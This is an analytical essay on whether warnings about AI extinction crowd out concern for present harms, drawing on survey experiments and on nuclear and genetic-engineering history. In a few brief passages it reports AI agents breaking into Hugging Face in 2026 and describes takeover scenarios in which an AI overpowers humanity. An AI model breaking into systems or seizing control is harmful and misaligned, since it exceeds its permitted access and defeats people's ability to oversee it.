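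Participants in the third study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential risks and more within AI's capability, even after reading about existential threats. They rated the impact of the two about the same. It would be strange if they thought extinction mattered no more than biased hiring. The rating scale may partly explain this result, because someone who rates the impact of mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

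The next table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings, with adjusted P values in parentheses. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| Rating | Study 1 (1–5 scale) | Study 2 (1–10 scale) | Study 3 (1–5 scale) | Study 3 (1–10 scale) |
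|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | – | +0.36 (0.37) | – | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | – | −0.42 (0.051) | – | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the figures for immediate risks is negative. If extinction stories crowded out concern about present harms, these figures would be negative. The exception comes from the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold. A defender of the distraction argument could fairly cite this result, since the drop is larger than any of the increases on the same scale.

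But the fall did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants. The rating rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, based on the unadjusted P value of 0.45. A true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result. The earlier fall may have been a fluke, or differences between the studies may explain it. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while participants in the third study rated all of them.

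In the first study, by contrast, reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, as expected if a shared feeling underlies both worries. The increase shrank to 0.12 in the third study and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that existential threats distract people from immediate harms. The results also don't consistently show that reading about existential threats increases concern about immediate harms.

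These experiments are good evidence against a strong, immediate distraction effect, but they have limits. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but the participants may still follow technology news more closely than other people do. They also read five items once and answered in the same session, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

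Ratings also don't force participants to prioritize, since they can give every danger a 10. Newspaper editors and legislators do have to prioritize, because front-page space and legislative time are limited. The first two studies had participants rank the risks as well, which forces a choice, but the article reports its test of distraction using the ratings.

Conversely, attention to present harms could reduce concern about catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk leave concern about bias intact. They also had one group read about immediate harms, but their article reports figures only for the effects of the existential risk stories, so we can't infer from them how reading about bias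 affects concern about extinction.

### Crowding out in politics

The experiments didn't test Narayanan's other version, in which campaigns compete for influence and money. Events in 2023 offer some evidence, because warnings about extinction became prominent that spring. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI followed in October and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023.

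Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to catastrophe and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said they did not mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international and national bodies could handle better.

This evidence doesn't show how much money or attention present harms would have received if nobody had warned about extinction. The Ford Foundation, for example, might have given even more. In the most drastic version of the distraction argument, legislators and donors abandon present harms, but that did not happen in the months when it should have been easiest to see.

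### Distinct worries in the same people

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, in which answers about existential risks formed one factor and answers about immediate risks another. This counts against the idea that people have a single fear of AI that they describe differently depending on the question.

Two worries can be distinct and still tend to occur in the same people, in the way that height and weight are different measurements but tall people are usually heavier. Suppose that worry about job losses and worry about extinction both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that the correlation between them is 0.6. That figure is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. The share of people above the median on one worry who are also above it on the other is then

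1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π ≈ 0.70

where arcsin is in radians. Among 1,000 people, 500 would be more worried than the median about jobs, and about 352 of those would also be more worried than the median about extinction. The other 148 would worry a good deal about jobs and relatively little about extinction. With no correlation the share would be 50 percent, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would be about 60 percent.

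Everyone in the example could explain how job losses differ from extinction, so a pollster would be wrong to conclude from the 70 percent overlap that the public can't tell them apart. The overlap could come from a shared feeling about both dangers, or from a belief that bears on both. For instance, a person who distrusts the leaders of AI companies, as about three-quarters of Americans do, has a reason to expect both careless layoffs and careless safety testing.

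Researchers could separate shared feeling from such reasons by varying only the feeling. They might show some people a distressing story about a chatbot and a child, and others a dry account of the same case with the same information. If those who saw the distressing version rated extinction as more likely, feeling would be the likelier explanation.

Strong feeling may also produce confusion. In a national survey of 1,820 Americans by Fleming and colleagues, liberals knew more than conservatives about climate change overall, but they were more inclined to blame it on the ozone hole, spray cans and toxic waste, which do not cause it. On questions about these false causes, scored from 0 (correct) to 4 (as wrong as possible), liberals averaged 2.5 and conservatives 2.1. People who believed in the false causes also tended to be more concerned about climate change and more supportive of measures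 against it.

One possible explanation is that people who care about the environment are ready to agree with almost any statement that blames pollution. Another is that believing in the false causes made them more concerned. The survey measured concern and beliefs at the same time, so it can't show which came first. If the first explanation is right and applies to AI, the people most alarmed about AI might be especially likely to believe that a measure prevents harms it can't affect.

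### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some people connect present harms to catastrophe because they think the harms lead to it. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the most careful defense of this view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the standard example, an extremely capable AI system pursues a badly chosen goal and overpowers humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Geoffrey Hinton seems to have had something similar in mind when he told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, were different from his and not "existentially serious".

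An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms. Each one weakens the institutions people need to recover from the next, until an event that a society with stronger institutions would have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage, and to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons.

The argument uses ideas from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts, as when the failure of one power station overloads others. Feedback can make the disturbance grow. If a government increases surveillance and citizens resist, for example, the government may respond with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small further disturbance changes the whole system.

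Kasirzadeh describes a scenario set in 2040 in which several problems make each other worse. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs never arrived in sufficient numbers. Fake content is so common that people can't agree on basic facts. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and constant surveillance makes citizens afraid to speak. Any of these problems might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to solve. For example, a country will struggle to respond to an attack on its grid if its people can't agree on basic facts.

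The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. Societies also recover from shocks, and her diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. She doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so people living through several bad years couldn't easily tell whether collapse was approaching. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a believer can always say the threshold is still ahead.

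Even so, if specialists can defend the accumulative path, a lay person who believes in it hasn't made a mistake about cause and effect. Someone who says that job losses and fake news will eventually bring everything down is stating Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in plain words. That person would also see retraining workers and labeling fake videos as ways to prevent catastrophe. Someone who expects only a decisive catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, might support both measures for other reasons but would not expect them to prevent it.

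Some present harms are much more strongly linked to catastrophe than others. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks from AI have existential implications. A biased hiring program can do serious injustice without making collapse more likely. Heavy dependence on AI in hospitals and banks, however, would make a dangerous system harder to shut down. Some incidents could also be warnings of something worse without causing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did, on a small scale, some of what people who worry about loss of control have predicted.

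An interviewer could find out which kind of merging is involved by asking people to imagine the present harm gone. If a truck driver says that self-driving trucks are how the machines will take over, the interviewer could ask whether a takeover would be less likely if the government guaranteed every displaced driver a good income. A driver who says no, because the country would still depend on machines to deliver its food, has a causal link in mind. A driver who says yes but can't explain why may be confusing a remedy for unemployment with a remedy for loss of control. If he says he had never connected the two and just doesn't like any of it, that sounds more like shared feeling.

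## How fear of the bomb shaped the test ban and nuclear power

Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1950s could point to both a present harm and a possible catastrophe from the same bombs. Testing them scattered radioactive dust, called fallout, that got into people's food, and using them in a war could kill many millions. In 1963 the campaigners won a treaty that stopped most of the fallout but let countries keep their bombs.

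People may have feared civilian nuclear reactors partly because of the bomb, even though a reactor can't explode like one. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have.

### Fallout in milk and teeth

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) says that the 1954 tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Drawing on Robert Divine's history of the test ban debate, Boyer describes the scare that followed, as radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk by 1959.

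Strontium resembles calcium, so growing children store it in their teeth and bones. Researchers collected baby teeth in St. Louis and found the strontium in them, according to UC Santa Barbara's *What Have They Done to the Rain*. The chemist Linus Pauling and other scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

The most important campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), went public in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement about "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". Another advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In 1960 speakers at a SANE rally in New York called for an end to the whole arms race. The campaign's message combined fallout and the arms race. The historian Spencer Weart, in an essay printed alongside Slovic (1994), *Perception of Risk and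 the Future of Nuclear Power*, writes that protest leaders admitted fallout was mainly a "stalking-horse" for the greater problem of nuclear war.

A mother who wanted a test ban to protect her children's milk was right about both the cause of the danger and the remedy. Someone who wanted a ban to prevent a war had to argue less directly, because both sides would keep the bombs they had. The ban might still slow the development of new weapons or lead to further agreements. Many people did reason this way, and newspapers welcomed the treaty as a first step, so people's merging of the two concerns was closer to a continuous line of reasoning than to confusion.

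By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt in testing. Boyer has no doubt that the campaign increased opposition to tests, but notes that the opposition weakened whenever tension with the Soviet Union rose and grew when tension eased. So greater fear of war did not always increase support for a ban, presumably because some people wanted their own side to have better bombs when war looked more likely.

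### The treaty of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union started again, and that autumn it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. According to History News Network, renewed protest led President John F. Kennedy to wait eight months before resuming atmospheric tests. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the speech that opened the way to an agreement.

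The movement against testing made a ban politically attractive, but the governments could also replace the atmospheric tests they gave up with underground ones. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* explains that Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban on atmospheric tests once Soviet scientists had shown they could improve their weapons by testing underground. UC Santa Barbara credits the baby teeth with convincing Kennedy to sign, which is too simple an explanation because Khrushchev had to sign as well.

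The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It greatly reduced fallout because the two countries with by far the most bombs moved their tests underground, though France and China did not join and kept testing above ground.

The treaty did much less to limit the weapons themselves. According to Boyer, the United States conducted more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before, and some of the bombs were fifty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The comparison is weaker because the halt in testing covered almost three of the five earlier years, but the treaty clearly did not stop weapons development. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1975 that it may have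 been "an ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

Joining the two dangers also had a drawback for people whose main concern was fallout. Pauling had asked what right a few states had to expose the whole world to it, and more than 9,000 scientists signed his petition to the United Nations. According to an article from Oxford University Press (2013), governments signed the treaty as a gesture of peace and so never had to decide whether the harm from testing was reason enough to stop it.

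### Why the movement faded

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the issue soon dropped off the list. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and it disbanded.

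One explanation is that the treaty removed the part of the danger people could see. Without strontium in their milk, people could easily forget the missiles in silos. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them". Boyer treats this loss of immediacy as one of several causes. Others were that treaties gave an appearance of progress while both sides kept building weapons, that government strategists taught the public the weapons existed to prevent their own use, and that the Vietnam War took up the energy of the people most likely to protest.

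The Vietnam explanation has a timing problem, because the Student Peace Union collapsed about a year before the major escalation of February 1965. A student group at the University of Wisconsin had switched from nuclear weapons to Vietnam as early as the fall of 1963, but few Americans were thinking about Vietnam then. The war better explains why the movement didn't recover. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

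The end of fallout is harder to separate from the thaw between the superpowers, because the same treaty ended the fallout and signaled the thaw. Boyer concedes that people had some reason to feel safer after 1963, since war had become less likely even though the arsenals were growing. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also attributes part of the decline to better relations, and adds that some activists were exhausted after ten years.

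If the absence of new tests were enough to make people stop protesting, some should have stopped during the halt in testing from 1958 to 1961. The superpowers exploded nothing in the atmosphere in those years, yet 64 percent named war as the most urgent problem in 1959, and SANE held its rally in New York in 1960. This is only a rough check, because strontium from earlier tests was still turning up in food and people knew the halt might end. The movement also revived in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when American and Soviet tests had been underground for well over a decade.

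The evidence suggests that fallout brought people into the movement who would not have marched against missiles, and that its disappearance made the remaining danger easier to ignore. But the Cold War eased at the same time, so we cannot tell from this one case whether most of those people would have left if only the fallout had ended.

### What a film about nuclear war changed

On November 20, 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about the destruction of Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence in a nuclear war. Supporters of disarmament hoped it would turn the country against nuclear weapons, and the Reagan administration feared it would. Because the film showed an imagined war, not harm that viewers were already suffering, it tested how a vivid picture of catastrophe affects the public by itself.

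Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They found that it did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a shift in favor of President Ronald Reagan, which the researchers interpret as people rallying around the flag.

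The results in Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), *Fallout From The Day After*, look very different. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to respondents. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it, and were less confident that anything they did could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

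The two studies can be reconciled. Crossen and colleagues mostly measured opinions about policy, which can stay the same even when people become more afraid. They also conducted their "before" interviews after weeks of publicity. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes among people who hadn't watched the film, and suggest that the controversy around it contributed. If so, the people Crossen and colleagues telephoned early in the evening had already felt much of the effect.

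The stated intentions are somewhat suspect, because people often tell interviewers they will do something and then don't, and the count of letters and calls gives no sign that many followed through. Officials had already worried about hopelessness in 1959, when Eisenhower's civil defense director complained that *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout kills the last survivors of a nuclear war, left audiences feeling that preparation was useless. The 1983 results suggest that he had a point about the feeling, but they don't show that it stopped anyone from acting.

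### Reactor accidents imagined as nuclear war

Around 1980, psychologists in Oregon asked people to describe a typical reactor accident. Slovic reports that people's descriptions resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and became more extreme after it.

People's estimates of the death toll were high too. In *Rating the Risks*, participants estimated how many people nuclear power would kill in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Multiplying the two answers showed that almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

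That comparison makes the public look a little more mistaken than it was, because the 3,300 figure includes only prompt deaths, and participants may have been thinking of cancers that appear decades later. The participants also weren't typical of the public. *Images of disaster*, which reports related surveys, drew its participants mostly from the University of Oregon and the local League of Women Voters.

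People could get these images from expert projections as well as from the bomb, so someone who expected 50,000 deaths might have been repeating an expert. According to Slovic, the earliest technical assessments of reactors described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation over an area the size of Pennsylvania. Those projections received enormous publicity, including in *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident that opened two weeks before Three Mile Island.

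The best data on what people associate with civilian nuclear technology concern waste. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, describes surveys that asked 3,334 people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. The United States was planning to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Respondents gave exactly 10,000 associations, and more than 56 percent fell into two negative categories.

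| Association | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 539 |
| "Danger" | 378 |
| "Death" | 306 |
| "Pollution" | 276 |
| Not in my backyard | 273 |
| War, annihilation, weapons or the military | 232 |
| "Safe" | 37 |

Slovic and colleagues argue that people have similar images of nuclear weapons, reactors and waste, and that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki explains why frightening images of nuclear technology prevailed over hopeful ones. Their count of what people associated with a nuclear waste repository gives this idea only modest support. About 2 percent of the associations mentioned war or weapons, fewer than mentioned not wanting the repository nearby. People could still have a fear that began with the bomb without thinking of bombs, and an association such as "death" could refer to weapons or waste. But most of the associations would also have fit a chemical dump.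 The median distance people wanted to live from the repository was 200 miles, compared with 100 miles for a chemical landfill.

Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, tested the link more directly. In their first experiment, with a representative sample of 904 Americans, they confirmed that attitudes toward the two technologies are related. In the second, which was exploratory, they gave 1,003 people persuasive information about one technology and found that it also changed opinions about the other. They think attitudes toward weapons may drive attitudes toward energy.

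This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose what people read. But it does not show that anyone mistook a power plant for a bomb, because a general unease about everything nuclear would produce the same result, as would the reasonable belief that a country with reactors can make weapons more easily. In the later *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, Baron (2022) again found the attitudes related.

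Hopes for nuclear power can also make people less afraid of the bomb. In the 1960s Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power, medical wonders and reactors in parklike settings. In a 1967 speech he said people did not need to fear their nuclear future, and he did not mention weapons. Boyer suspects that the appealing image of the reactor helped make the bomb seem less frightening, and counts it among the causes of the apathy after 1963. Campaigners who rely on people having the same feeling about all uses of a technology may find that its manufacturers can use that feeling too.

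### From Three Mile Island to German coal

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time. Slovic explains its effect with what he calls signal value. People learn little about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests to them that worse is coming. Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell for about a decade and a half.

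After the accident, American regulators tightened their rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, which made reactors safer and more expensive. But utilities had begun to cancel orders earlier in the 1970s, when demand for electricity fell short of forecasts and building costs rose, so the new rules can't explain why the industry stopped growing.

Reactions to the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union varied. In surveys just before and just after the accident, McDaniels found that people afterward dreaded nuclear power more and thought its risks were better known, but rated its consequences as less severe, perhaps because some had imagined something even worse. The accident mattered more in Germany because its fallout reached much of the country.

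Germans had protested at reactor sites since the 1970s. According to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), a government of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later put off the final closures until the 2030s. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks. Merkel's government almost immediately took eight older reactors offline, and they never reopened. By May, the government had returned to the 2022 deadline.

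To estimate the closures' effects, Jarvis and colleagues used hourly records to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Burning coal releases fine particles and other pollutants that shorten the lives of people who breathe them. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports the researchers' early estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

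The 2020 paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from those deaths. The figure of 1,100 comes from the 2020 paper, so it may also be too high. But even the lower estimates are well above what the researchers think Germany gained from a smaller risk of accidents and less waste to store. Germany has since closed all 17 reactors it was running in 2011. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a more recent analysis, also finds that the closures increased carbon emissions.

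These deaths resulted from fearing a rare disaster more than a steady harm, and they are poor evidence of what happens when people confuse reactors with bombs. The Germans who marched in March 2011 were reacting to a reactor accident, and closing reactors, as they demanded, does prevent reactor accidents. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, the marchers misjudged how likely and how deadly another accident would be, and what would replace the reactors. The closures stayed popular, with 81 percent in favor in 2015. The deaths from the extra coal smoke are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the particular people who died from it.

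### Money and mistrust

Others think that fear is blamed too much for nuclear power's troubles. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favors the technology, argues in *Nuclear Cognition* that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and then mention waste, accidents and radiation. But perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do, and over the long run opinion has followed worries about energy shortages.

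Recent polls fit this. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found in May that 77 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy, matching the record high, at a time of high concern about energy. The pollster also publishes advice on raising support, and other surveys give lower figures. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* reports that support rose from 33 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in 2024. Whatever the true level, support rose while people could still associate nuclear power with the bomb. An eighty-year-old association can't by itself explain why support rises in one decade and falls in another.

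Economics can't explain everything either. Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors was political, and Jarvis and colleagues point out that it did not follow any change in the reactors' economics. The economic explanation is much more convincing in the United States, where utilities were cancelling reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The public had better reason to distrust the people in charge than engineers liked to admit. In a 1989 national survey, 68 percent of Americans disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose problems with nuclear waste promptly and fully. The department also ran the country's weapons plants, which had leaked so much radioactive waste over the decades that officials expected the cleanup to cost more than $150 billion. The releases from the plant at Hanford, Washington, in the 1940s and 1950s had only recently become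 public. The connection between weapons and civilian waste was real, since the same agency would handle both, and someone who remembered Hanford and voted against Yucca Mountain was judging that agency by its record.

The department tried to win people back by reorganizing itself and promising to do better, but the share of Nevadans who said they would vote against the repository rose from 69 percent in 1989 to 80 percent in 1991. Slovic and colleagues compare the problem to that of a bookkeeper who embezzles once, after which a hundred honest days do little to restore trust. Slovic thought public relations would not help, but that strict, competent regulation, more public control and a long record without trouble might.

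### How far AI resembles the bomb

AI companies already share the nuclear industry's problem with trust because, like the Department of Energy, they are asking a distrustful public to believe their own accounts of safety. Neither Three Mile Island nor the break-in at Hugging Face killed anyone, but when a technology is new, people can take even an incident that does little damage as a sign that worse ones will follow.

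AI safety campaigners could also end up with a partial remedy like the test ban. A law that kept children away from chatbots would address a harm many voters care about but leave the most capable systems unchanged. It might satisfy people as the treaty did, although the history of the 1960s suggests the wider political mood would matter as much as the law.

As a present harm, though, fallout was unusually easy to trace and prevent. It came only from nuclear explosions, and a laboratory could measure it in a child's tooth. When a truck driver loses his job, AI, a recession and a bad manager may all have contributed, and no test can separate their effects. Atmospheric explosions were also hard to hide, and an agreement between a few governments could end most of them. AI development is harder to detect and restrict, because many companies in many countries train systems indoors and anyone can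 download some of those systems.

Everyone who feared nuclear war knew about Hiroshima, but people who fear losing control of AI have no comparable event and have to rely on arguments, small incidents and films. *The Day After* suggests that a film can make people more frightened and less hopeful without changing what they want the government to do. Its viewers had already seen photographs of a real nuclear attack, so it is doubtful that fiction alone would have more effect on opinion about AI.

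Everyday uses and catastrophic risks are more closely linked in AI than in nuclear technology. Reactors and warheads are different machines, and closing a reactor does not eliminate any warheads. The same AI model can help a child with homework and run commands on a company's servers, so a bad experience with it as an assistant may be useful evidence about how it would behave as an agent. AI's benefits are also easier to notice, since more than a billion people use it, while few people think of a reactor when they turn on a lamp.

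## How fears about genetic engineering moved from laboratories to food

People came to fear genetic engineering without a disaster like Hiroshima. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some feared that a dangerous new microbe would escape from a laboratory, though nobody had seen this happen. Twenty-five years later, most Europeans told pollsters they didn't want genetically modified (GM) food, and the argument had largely moved from escaped microbes to crops such as soya and maize.

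### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm about genetic engineering. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wrote an open letter asking researchers to pause some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* reports that it covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those that involved animal tumor viruses or made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

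The same research that worried biologists also attracted investors. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment increased fears that cancer-causing genes could cross between species and leave the laboratory, and also encouraged entrepreneurs.

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume genetic engineering experiments with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the conference with leading to the 1976 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It also describes the meeting's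 purpose as managing the risk that researchers would create harmful microbes by accident, which left out biological weapons and the question of whether anyone besides scientists should have a say.

### What the public added in Cambridge

People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, raised that question the following year, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments in the second-highest of the NIH's four containment classes. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings in the summer of 1976 and warned that the researchers might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council asked for a temporary halt, and the city appointed a review board of local residents, most of whom knew little about molecular biology.

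After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the residents on the board concluded in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. They recommended better training, checks on the bacteria that laboratories used, and monitoring for escaped organisms. Their recommendations did not mention the monster. The council passed a law the next month.

Public alarm therefore added little to the scientists' list of dangers, but it changed who had to take precautions and who could check that they did. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions that took its money, whereas the Cambridge law covered private companies too. The city also got its own committee to oversee the work. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so the law can't have harmed research there much, although companies might have come anyway to be near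 Harvard and MIT.

Congress considered national legislation in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. Researchers had tested the weakened bacteria and found them unlikely to spread or cause disease, and nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA. Critics pointed out that by then universities and companies also stood to make a lot of money. Both the safety evidence and the money may have influenced the NIH, but the test results gave it a reason it had lacked in 1975 to loosen the rules.

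### GM food arrives in Europe

By 1990 European governments had laws requiring approval before anyone released or sold a GM organism. Officials and companies hoped these laws would also prevent public opposition. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that this hope failed in 1996, when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States. Demonstrators protested against a shipment of soybeans in the Danish port of Aarhus. In Austria more than a million people signed a 1997 petition to ban GM food and gene patents, according to *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

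*Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) reports a spring 2001 survey of about 16,000 people in the European Union. Seventy-one percent did not want genetically modified food, and 95 percent wanted the right to choose. Fifty-six percent said the food was dangerous, 17 percent said it was not, and the rest did not know. A sizable group therefore rejected the food without being sure it was dangerous.

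Americans seemed much more relaxed, but pollsters had often asked them different questions. Bonny notes that one regular American survey mainly mentioned advantages of the technology, such as needing fewer pesticides. HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed* describes an analysis of more than 1,600 questions from 241 studies, which found that differences in wording might explain much of Europe's apparent hostility. Wording can't explain all of it, though, because European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands and American supermarkets mostly did not.

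### Tomatoes without genes

People who thought that Europeans rejected GM food out of ignorance liked to cite one survey question. The Eurobarometer, a European Commission survey, asked whether this statement was true or false: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." It is false, because all tomatoes contain genes. In 1999, 35 percent of Europeans got it right, 35 percent got it wrong and 30 percent said they did not know. Marris and colleagues often heard supporters of GM food say that 70 percent of the public believed the statement, a figure that wrongly includes everyone who said they did not know.

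The item was designed to detect more than ignorance. The Eurobarometer's researchers took it and two similar statements from remarks in focus groups. Gaskell and colleagues call these statements "menacing images" because each one suggests contamination, infection or monsters. The table shows the percentage of people in the 15 pre-2004 EU countries who correctly called each statement false.

| False statement | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
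|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tomatoes have no genes, but GM tomatoes do | 35 | 35 | 36 | 41 |
| Eating GM fruit could modify a person's own genes | 48 | 42 | 49 | 54 |
| GM animals are always bigger than ordinary ones | 36 | 34 | 38 | 45 |

Opposition to GM food grew a great deal between 1996 and 1999, but the share of people who knew that ordinary tomatoes have genes stayed the same, so ignorance about tomatoes can't explain the growth. Fewer people answered the fruit question correctly, which suggests that the idea of catching something from GM food spread a little during the controversy.

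Comparisons with the United States also count against ignorance as the main cause. Hallman (2000), *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology*, describes research finding that Europeans knew more about the science than Americans but liked biotechnology less. Europeans also held at least twice as many threatening images of it. A later American result fits this pattern less well. *Tomatoes Have Genes?*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, cites a Rutgers University survey of 1,200 Americans in which 43 percent believed that ordinary tomatoes have no genes. That is a larger share than in Europe in 1999, but Americans still thought GM food less risky and more useful than Europeans did, so people can evidently hold this image of ordinary tomatoes without being especially afraid of GM food.

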